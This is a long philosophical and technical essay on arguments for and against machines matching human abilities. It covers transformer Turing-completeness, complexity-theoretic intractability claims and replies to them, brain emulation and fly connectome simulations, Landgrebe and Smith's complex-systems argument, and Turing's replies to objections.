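Some simpler models are limited by what they can represent. An n-gram model predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, so no single n-gram model can add whole numbers of every length. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the type of limit they involve: human-level language might be uncomputable, take too long to compute, be impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, exceed what the models can represent, or not be a computational process at all. Guerzhoy finds that a surprisingly large number of the arguments are really about learning, even when they seem to be about something else. For example, critics who say that language models lack an internal model of the world have usually not shown that a large network couldn't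 contain one.

### Transformers as universal machines

Some neural networks are also Turing-complete, meaning they can imitate every Turing machine, as Turing's universal machine can. In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag described Turing-complete networks whose units feed back into one another. In 2019 Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is Turing-complete if its working memory is unlimited.

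A transformer writes its output one piece at a time, and before each piece it can look back over what it has already written. In the 2019 proof, each piece records one step of the imitated machine: its new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. The transformer doesn't store the tape, so to find the symbol on the current square, it looks back to the machine's last visit to that square and reads what the machine wrote then.

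The proof assumes the transformer can write as many pieces of text as the computation has steps and calculate with unlimited precision. Real transformers can do neither, so strictly speaking they are finite machines, as is every laptop.

A bigger limitation is that Turing-completeness is easy to achieve. Even the Game of Life, in which the squares of a grid turn on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on, is Turing-complete. A Turing-complete system can run any program that someone supplies, but somebody still has to find the program that does what a human does. In the proof about transformers, the mathematicians chose the weights themselves, so the proof gives no reason to think that training on examples would produce a network that can run a given program, and it doesn't show how many examples this would take.

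### A theorem that finding the program is infeasible

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept nearly everything that the existence arguments try to prove. They assume that human thought is computation, that a program with human-like behaviour exists, and even that it runs quickly. But they claim to prove that finding such a program by learning from human behaviour is intractable. They conclude that any system people build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one of its coherent abilities, such as language.

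The argument uses some standard ideas from complexity theory. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps for an input of size n is at most about nᶜ for some fixed c. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where a finished grid is easy to check but the solution may be hard to find. Nobody knows whether P and NP are the same, though most computer scientists believe they are not. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

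Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, free of errors, and use any learning method that anyone ever invents. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b, both written as strings of 0s and 1s, and n is the length of the situations. The examples come from a distribution D, which specifies how often each pair occurs. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that a human might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that computes an algorithm A with

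Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left-hand side is the probability that A behaves in a human-like way in a randomly chosen situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a small margin that must not shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. For example, if 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, so with n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program only has to succeed 1.01 per cent of the time. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time she tries, as long as her chance of finding one is not negligible.

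The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody has a source of examples, each of which pairs a string of n bits with the answer 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program no longer than k always gives the right answer, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to determine which. This sounds easy, but Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that learning programs from examples is NP-hard, and van Rooij and colleagues use that work to show that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. They then argue by contradiction:

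1. Suppose that some fast learning method solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and give the method its examples. Treat the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Run the method several times, test each resulting program on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program does noticeably better than a coin, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.
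5. This procedure solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts its intractability. So no fast learning method solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.

The theorem assumes that some problems in NP are not in BPP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with random choices and a small chance of error. The procedure above uses random samples and has a small chance of error, and so do the steps that connect Hirahara's problem to the rest of NP. So if every problem in NP were also in BPP, there would be no contradiction. The assumption is unproven, but experts widely believe it, and it implies that P and NP are different.

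### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts the assumption about NP but argues that D changes its meaning. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as a description of how humans behave, but their proof lets D be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on the artificial examples of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case step 2 of the proof would not work.

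If the method has to work for every such D, the proof is valid. But then Dr. Ingenia's problem is to learn anything at all from examples, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn. Cryptographers rely on this when they design functions that scramble their inputs.

Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics refers to humans, so the same proof would show that computers cannot feasibly learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, which a neural network learned to do well in 2012. It would also show that they cannot feasibly learn the trivial task of separating bright pictures from dark ones.

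The theorem is about the worst case, and a particular case can be much easier. For example, it is NP-hard in general to choose true or false for each of many variables so that a list of conditions all hold, but it is easy if no condition mentions more than two variables. To establish their conclusion, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

One might reply that people with pencil and paper can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour must include some of the unlearnable functions. Guerzhoy answers that learning may be much easier if the examples include people's written working. Without it, the task can become impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, nobody could learn to predict the messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key. But a machine that had the key could encrypt messages just as well, so encrypting messages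 is not a human ability that machines lack.

Every learning method is also built to favor some patterns over others, which can make a particular task feasible. The networks that succeeded with photographs, for example, look for the same features in every part of a picture. Nobody knows whether any method favors the right patterns for learning everything that humans do. Guerzhoy claims only that van Rooij and colleagues have not shown such learning to be infeasible.

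Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem. Psychologists who accept the theorem still cite it as a reason why AI systems cannot have the general abilities of humans.

The theorem's very low standard creates another problem for van Rooij and colleagues. A language model chooses each piece of text from tens of thousands of possibilities, and far more often than chance its choice is something a human might have written. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may be practical in very simple situations, but say that the computation required becomes astronomical as situations approach the complexity of real life. But the theorem only describes how the computation grows as n increases without limit. It does not give the amount required for real situations, which have a definite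 size.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues from evolution that if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This counts against the broader claim in van Rooij and colleagues' abstract that creating systems with human-level cognition is intrinsically intractable. The argument does not apply to learning from recorded behaviour, because evolution had no record of human behaviour to copy.

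Limits on computation also apply to people. If no feasible computer can solve a problem, neither can a brain that a computer can feasibly simulate. People manage by solving the easier cases or accepting imperfect answers, and machines can do the same. The essayist Gwern argues that complexity is highly unlikely to keep the effects of AI small, partly because machines can use more resources and partly because a small advantage in intelligence can bring a large advantage in results.

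### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the version of the true-or-false problem in which each condition mentions at most three variables. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n), which grows more slowly than any true exponential.

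This does not affect the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues. The new algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so it leaves open whether P equals NP, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* notes. The theorem's assumption would fail only if every problem in NP were in BPP, and the algorithm doesn't show that. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that P and NP are different, but they can be different even though the hypothesis is false.

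The refutation weakens some of what van Rooij and colleagues say about the theorem. They write that scaling up will require astronomical resources and that the resulting systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations. But if a problem is NP-hard and the assumption about BPP is true, it follows only that the time needed to solve it grows faster than any polynomial. Researchers can no longer use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as they often did, to show that such a problem takes exponential time.

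The difference may be small in practice. For a formula with a million variables, the new expression gives about e to the power 270,000 steps instead of e to the power 1,000,000, and both are far too many to carry out. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Anthropic's paper states clearly that its result has no implications for solving formulas in practice.

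### What a claim must specify to be worth disputing

The existence arguments succeed because they leave out the details that would make the claim hard to satisfy. The intractability theorem has a similar gap, because it never describes human behaviour precisely enough to show that this behaviour is hard to learn. A substantive claim about whether a machine can do what humans do has to specify the task, the accuracy, the resource limits and the method of construction.

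Turing's 1950 forecast about the imitation game specified all of these except the method of construction. Its storage limit of about 10⁹ binary digits rules out a lookup table. With 30 symbols and one bit for each history, the table would fill the memory after six typed characters.

The claim should specify how the machine is built, because otherwise people could satisfy it in unintended ways, such as hiding a person in the box, cloning a surgeon, or having programmers write out all the answers in advance. A claim about learning should also specify what the machine learns from and how much, because a method that needs more examples than humanity could ever produce is no more useful than Block's table. Turing estimated that about sixty people might finish the programming in fifty years if they worked steadily and threw nothing away. He suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind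 and then educating it.

Turing's forecast was specific enough to turn out wrong, unlike the claim that a matching program exists on paper. The forecast was wrong at least about the date, since no program played the game that well in 2000.

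## Copying a brain: the emulation argument and the claim that brains cannot be modelled

Engineers who want a program that does what a person does might not have to search for one, because they could copy the person's brain. In 2010 Chalmers turned this idea into an argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
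4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers chose this narrow definition because, if a defeater were anything that could prevent AI, the argument would conclude only that there will be AI unless something prevents it.

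### Who rejects which premise

Chalmers draws on biology to support the first premise, arguing that the brain, like every other organ, appears to be a machine. Lucas rejects this premise because of Gödel's theorem, and people who think a nonphysical soul or mind helps to control behaviour reject it too. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence that anything nonphysical influences behaviour in a way that people could not emulate.

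He gives two reasons for the second premise. The first is that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes to any desired accuracy, so it can also simulate any machine made of them. This is a version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, which is still a conjecture. The second reason is that people keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no apparent limit.

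Penrose rejects the second premise, as did the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that human thought does not consist of following rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers replies that AI need not be a computer, so engineers could use whatever physics the brain uses. This reply saves the argument by making it a prediction about artefacts rather than computers, but Chalmers must then give up the first of his two reasons, which was about what computers can simulate.

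Searle and Block reject the third premise because they think an emulation could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind or intelligence. Chalmers disagrees, but for this argument he measures intelligence by behaviour. The third premise is then true almost by definition, and the argument depends mainly on the second.

An emulation of a surgeon would match that surgeon, not the best human at every task. Making the copy more accurate would not make it any cleverer, although it might run on faster hardware or work in a team with other copies.

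When a critic objected that the brain may be too complex to emulate, Chalmers answered with a rough timetable, which he admitted was not science. He thought it more than likely that people could simulate individual cells, their connections and the changes in those connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third century for the body and its surroundings.

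### The argument from evolution

Chalmers has a second argument for the same conclusion. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. They would not have to copy a brain or follow evolution's route.

This assumes that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, explain why our own existence may be poor evidence for that assumption. Anyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where human-level intelligence evolved, whether it evolves on almost every planet with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This is an observation selection effect.

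The same effect weakens Guerzhoy's appeal to evolution. In a big enough universe, even an exponentially unlikely event would happen somewhere, and only observers there could remark on it.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you learn that your room is one of the first ten.

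- The Self-Sampling Assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Heads would have put you in the first ten rooms for certain, and tails would have done so with a probability of 1 per cent. So the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101.
- The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is itself evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you learn your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. Afterwards the two are equally likely.

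On the first approach, the fact that we evolved is no evidence of how hard it was, because all observers would find that they had evolved. On the second, the same fact makes it far more probable that it was easy, because easy evolution would produce far more observers like us. The second approach therefore supports the evolutionary argument, but it seems to settle a biological question with hardly any biological evidence.

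Other animals provide evidence that doesn't depend on this dispute. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses developed memory and tool use independently of our ancestors, and crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches. Humans could have existed to observe this even if those animals had not become intelligent, so the steps from worm to octopus were probably not extremely unlikely, at least on a planet like Earth. But neurons evolved earlier and may have required a lot of luck, and we can't tell from other animals how hard it was to get from crow-level to human-level intelligence, because no other surviving species has done it.

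Engineers might try to repeat evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive in animals at any time. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 calculations a second. To run a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to carry out

10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷

calculations a second. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote managed 10¹⁶. Engineers could save a lot, because evolution spent much of its effort on things like immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether the saving would be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. Chalmers accepted that doubts like these leave the evolutionary argument in a secondary role, behind emulation.

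### Which brains people have mapped and simulated

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines emulation more strictly than Chalmers does. Under its definitions, a simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

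To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of which neurons connect to which, called a connectome. To make one, they preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes. The table shows how far mapping and simulation have come.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Simulation |
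|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete for about ten animals | Models with a simulated body reproduce basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | Over 166,000, including the nerve cord | Complete for a male's brain and nerve cord and for a female's brain | Whole-brain models predict which neurons respond in feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Images of whole brains, with tracing unfinished | Models of single circuits predict activity that controls the eyes |
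| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Pieces of cortex, with partly guessed wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 cells fully checked | Networks approaching the size of a brain, with simplified neurons and no real person's wiring |

The fruit fly is the best test so far. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated the entire brain of a female fly from its connectome. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives while the total slowly leaks away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes how little else the model contains. All the neurons have the same threshold, delays and other settings. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is

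w = c · s · n

where n is the number of synapses (points of contact) from *j* to *i*, s is +1 if *j* excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and c is a single number for the whole brain, which the researchers found by trial and error. Suppose that c is 0.25 and a neuron fires at a total of 7. One signal through ten excitatory synapses adds 2.5, so three such signals in quick succession would make the neuron fire.

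This crude model works surprisingly well. When Shiu and colleagues switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* puts its accuracy in predicting motor behaviour at 95 per cent. That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but feeding and grooming are a small part of what flies do, and the figure does not show how well the model would predict courtship or fighting. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that another model, of the fly's visual system, accurately predicts which neurons respond to different sights.

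In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, connected the whole-brain model to a virtual fly that walks, feeds and cleans itself. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) reports that every 15 milliseconds, software turns events in the virtual world into signals to sensory neurons, then reads a handful of output neurons: two for turning, one for walking speed and one for extending the mouthparts. A second model supplies the input from the eyes, and Eon's team acknowledges that this part is unfinished. The female connectome lacks the nerve cord, which carries commands to the body in a real fly, so something other than the copied brain had to turn "walk faster" into leg movements. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company planned to emulate a mouse within two years.

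The male map, published in September 2026, does include the nerve cord. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* puts its total at more than 166,000 neurons. Within days people had posted videos of virtual flies playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault looked at the code where he could find it, and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the programs did not run all the way from sensation to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber had been trained on a single track, made little use of visual input, and could not play other tracks. Some other projects added so much training on top of the connectome that the connectome hardly mattered. He considers a full loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

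A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of the neurons themselves. One fly-brain model discussed in Machine Learning for Science (2024) also leaves out chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, cells other than neurons, and direct electrical connections. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody knows which of these details an emulation needs. They rated existing simulations on ten criteria, and none scored highly on all of them.

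Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, yet forty years later simulations of the worm reproduce only basic behaviours. This is partly because mapping a brain destroys it, while measuring what its neurons do requires a living animal, so data of both kinds from one individual are very rare. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while telling each neuron apart. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording a whole mammalian brain this way to remain extremely difficult. Without such recordings, researchers would have to infer how a neuron behaves from its structure, which they do not yet know how to do.

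Complete brain maps are also still far from human scale. In forty years the largest grew from 302 neurons in the worm to about 166,000 in the male fly, a factor of 550. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 for zebrafish larvae, but at that rate mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Processing speed is less of a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern chip can calculate fast enough for a simple simulation of a mouse brain, though it has too little memory.

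None of this contradicts the second premise, because Chalmers allowed centuries for it to come true. It does show that the premise is a forecast about data and technique and does not follow from physics alone.

### Turing's warning

Turing warned in 1950 that working out a program from its behaviour can be hopeless even for a small computer, so studying what a person says and does may not be an easier way to find their program than examining their brain under a microscope. He had put a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and replied to one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict its answer to a number nobody had tried. He thought that even a thousand years might not be enough.

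Guerzhoy's example of messages encrypted with a secret key poses the same difficulty. Neither example shows that human abilities are equally hard to learn, because much of what people do has patterns that others can pick up, whereas Turing's program may have been designed to scramble its input.

The warning does apply to parts of an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that passive recordings of neurons often fit many different settings of a model, and that researchers need to switch neurons on and off and see what changes. Researchers could have quickly opened Turing's machine and read its program, but a connectome gives them only part of a brain's program.

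Turing was answering the argument that humans cannot be machines because nobody can find a complete set of laws for human behaviour. His machine had a program, but observers would have failed to find it too. So failing to find such laws is not evidence that there are none.

### The claim that nobody can model a brain

Landgrebe and Smith accept that there may be laws and deny that anyone could ever put them to use. They set out their case in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) and defended it in an essay of October 2026. They are strict materialists, so they need neither a soul nor Penrose's physics, and their objection is the strongest one against the second premise. It runs roughly as follows:

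1. A computer can only carry out algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely a human body in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts, and the set of states it can be in can change. Partial models are possible, and Landgrebe and Smith count language models among them. But they argue that intelligence requires the whole system to work, and point out that drugs and brain diseases do harm even though they disturb only part of it.

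Their mathematical argument for the third step is about ergodicity. Suppose that X(t) is some quantity that changes over time. The process is ergodic with respect to X if the average over one very long history equals the average over all possible histories at one moment, which mathematicians call the expected value, E[X]:

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

Dice are ergodic in this sense. You can roll one die a million times or a million dice once, and the average will be very close to 3.5 either way. A process is non-ergodic if the average over time does not settle, or settles at a value other than E[X].

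Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

so average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins as often as she loses multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, which is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5 per cent.

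After two rounds, four players who start with $100 and get the four possible sequences have $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, but three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds, a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents, while a few extremely lucky players bring the expected wealth to about $13,150.

A machine learning model's small average error on its training examples predicts a small error on new cases if the new cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic and keep producing situations unlike those of the past. If they are right, good results in training would not guarantee good results in future situations.

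They are right that the guarantee disappears, but a method without a guarantee can still work. Their example also shows that a non-ergodic process can be modelled. A program of a few lines can simulate Peters's gamble perfectly, and the calculation above gives exact answers about it. Landgrebe and Smith concede that real complex systems differ from this simple case. The difference is that nobody knows the rules of those systems, so the argument rests on the claim that nobody ever will, and ergodicity adds little to it.

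### Three objections to the argument from physics

If a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system, as Deutsch's principle states, it can simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith have three objections to this argument.

They first object that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They are right, and the second premise of the emulation argument has the same weakness because it depends on the principle.

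Landgrebe and Smith next object that simulating a system requires knowing its equations and its starting state. An exact simulation of a brain would require specifying the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, along with everything the brain exchanges energy and information with, and nobody can measure all that. Their claim is therefore that we can never get a full description of the brain, not that the brain would be uncomputable if we had one.

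This objection would be decisive if an emulation had to be exact, but Chalmers asks only for approximate patterns of behaviour. A surgeon keeps her skill while heat jostles every molecule in her brain and her blood replaces many of them, so her skill cannot depend on the exact state of 10²⁶ particles. The example of drugs shows that some details matter, but not that all of them do. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open how many matter, and experiments on worms and flies may answer that question.

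Finally, they object that even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and could not predict an open environment. But a person is also only one history of such a system, and no human can predict an open environment either. If the simulated surgeon responded to each new patient as the real one would, she would do everything the real one does.

### Whether a machine has to predict the world

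In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) replies to the first edition of the book, mainly objecting that Landgrebe and Smith mistake the aim of AI. They assume that engineers must emulate the human nervous system, whereas most AI researchers want to know how much of cognition, such as reasoning, perception and language, a computer can carry out by any means. He compares their argument to a proof that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. His reply defends AI without defending emulation, so it does not affect the second premise. But it means the claim about machines could be true even if nobody ever copies a brain.

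Rapaport also distinguishes "cannot yet" from "cannot ever". The book's evidence is that no known mathematics can fully model complex systems, but it concludes that none ever could. To prove this, Landgrebe and Smith would need something like the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, and they offer none. Instead they cite the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not come. They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which would violate well-established laws of physics, but no such law rules out AGI.

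Landgrebe and Smith have a partial defence. Chalmers's second premise is about what people will be able to do within centuries, so they can refute it by showing that nobody will obtain a model of the brain in that time, even if such a model is logically possible. But their evidence for this weaker claim is that nobody has obtained one so far, and physicists before Newton could have said the same about the motions of the planets.

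Rapaport points out that the book defines a complex system almost as one that nobody can model well enough to predict. That makes the third step of the book's argument trivially true and leaves the second in need of proof. The definition is also broad. In the 2026 essay, complex systems include all organisms and all of inanimate nature, and the book's examples include steam engines and computers, which people build anyway.

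The most important question is whether a machine needs a predictive model of the world. Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They also hold that the brain is entirely material. So by their own account, a material system copes with an open world that nobody can model.

A system can often cope by reacting instead of predicting. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast, by measuring the temperature and correcting it. A driver who sees an unfamiliar object in the road brakes before identifying it. Rapaport points out that people also crash cars, miss puns and respond badly in emergencies, so a machine that sometimes did so would not thereby fall short of them. He adds that leaving out some details may be necessary for acting at all, since a mind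 that took in every detail would be overwhelmed.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a computer is not just any physical object, and that somebody would have to model what the brain does when it reacts before a computer could do the same. Evolution is a partial counterexample, since it produced brains without a mathematical model. Training a neural network is similar, because engineers do not need to understand the finished network. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a network is still a mathematical model, and that training can't produce an adequate one either.

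That is a claim about what training can achieve, and one can check it task by task. For example, in the 2022 edition Landgrebe and Smith wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a neural network that could respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. By July 2023 Rapaport thought ChatGPT arguably did what they had called impossible, although he denied it understood what it was saying.

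## What counts as doing what a human does

If Rapaport was right about ChatGPT, the program did what a person does if good replies are enough, and did not if the speaker must also mean something by them. The answer depends on the verb "do", which covers at least four kinds of task:

- In a result task, only the product counts. A correct proof is correct whether a professor or a computer wrote it.
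- A bodily task requires action in the physical world. A nurse turns a patient over in bed and a plumber replaces a valve, and a perfect description of the work is no substitute for it.
- A status task requires whoever does it to be a certain kind of being, or to have a certain relationship with other people. Examples are serving on a jury, giving birth, and keeping a promise made as someone's friend.
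- An inner task seems to require a state of mind, such as understanding a poem or enjoying strawberries and cream.

Most jobs combine several kinds of activity. A nurse works out a dose, lifts a patient, signs the record as a registered nurse, and perhaps cares whether the patient recovers. If a machine did only some of these things, people could disagree about whether it was nursing.

### Why Turing left out the body

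Turing wanted to test the intellect alone. He wrote that no engineer or chemist claimed to be able to make a material indistinguishable from human skin, and that even if one could, there would be little point in dressing a thinking machine in it. Players in the imitation game may boast about their strength or heroism, but the interrogator cannot ask them to demonstrate either.

In Hofstadter's *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), one student objects that somebody else might require a thinking machine to dance like a person. Another replies that a machine able to talk intelligently on any subject can think, whether or not it can tap-dance. One contributor to Consciousness Online defends Turing similarly, arguing that people show intelligence in conversation, whereas recognising and handling objects would require a robot.

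This is a reasonable defence of the game as a test of thinking. But "everything a human can do" includes physical work such as plumbing, and success in the game would not show that a machine can do it. The line between mind and body may also be less sharp than Turing hoped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who doubted that anything could pass the test without drawing on abilities to sense and move.

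Most bodily tasks are judged by their physical results. A plumber who stops a pipe from leaking has succeeded, and so has a robot that does the same, though only experiments can show how many such jobs robots can do. In a few bodily tasks, the manner also counts. Running a marathon, for example, means covering 42 kilometres on foot, so a car that covers the distance faster than any runner has not run one.

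### Turing's "various disabilities"

Turing used the name "arguments from various disabilities" for objections which grant that machines may do everything already mentioned but insist that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X include several kinds of task. Learning from experience and using words properly are close to result tasks, and being beautiful depends on the body. Falling in love seems to be an inner task, while making someone else fall in love is a result task, though the result occurs in another person's mind.

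Turing observed that people usually gave no support for these claims, and he thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen. Those machines were ugly, and each had one narrow purpose and was useless for a slightly different one, so people concluded that all machines had to be like that. He compared these people to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

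This may explain why people believed machines had these disabilities, but it does not show that they were wrong. Someone who has watched machines master one task after another and concludes that they will master all of them is also generalising from a sample.

Turing therefore answered several of the claims separately. He replied that the claim that machines cannot make mistakes rests on a confusion between two kinds of error. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault, which an abstract machine cannot have because it is a mathematical fiction. An error of conclusion is a false statement, and a machine can make one, for example by typing "0 = 1" repeatedly. A machine that generalised from experience would sometimes reach false conclusions even if all its parts worked correctly.

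Critics also said that a machine could not be the subject of its own thought. Turing replied that when a machine is solving x² − 40x − 11 = 0, it is natural to call the equation its subject matter. In that sense a machine could be its own subject matter, for example when it helps write its own programs or predicts the effect of changes to its structure. This answers the critics only if by "thought" they meant processing information about something, which they probably did not.

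Turing thought that complaints about machines' lack of varied behavior were just complaints about their small memories, since until recently a store of even a thousand digits had been very rare. This explanation was incomplete, because a large memory is useless without a program that makes good use of it. But he was right that the lack of variety was not permanent.

The claim that a machine can never do anything really new comes from Ada Lovelace. In 1842 she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him. A programmer can know every rule in a program without knowing what it will print. Turing thought people overlooked this because they assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

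Turing thought that people might be able to make a machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream, but that it would be idiotic to try. He took a machine's inability to enjoy them seriously only because it contributes to other inabilities, such as the difficulty of friendship between a person and a machine that share few pleasures.

Turing suspected that many of these objections were about consciousness. When someone explained how a machine could do one of the things on the list, critics were unimpressed, because any method a machine used would be mechanical and strike them as "rather base". The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had stated the underlying view in 1949, when he said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it.

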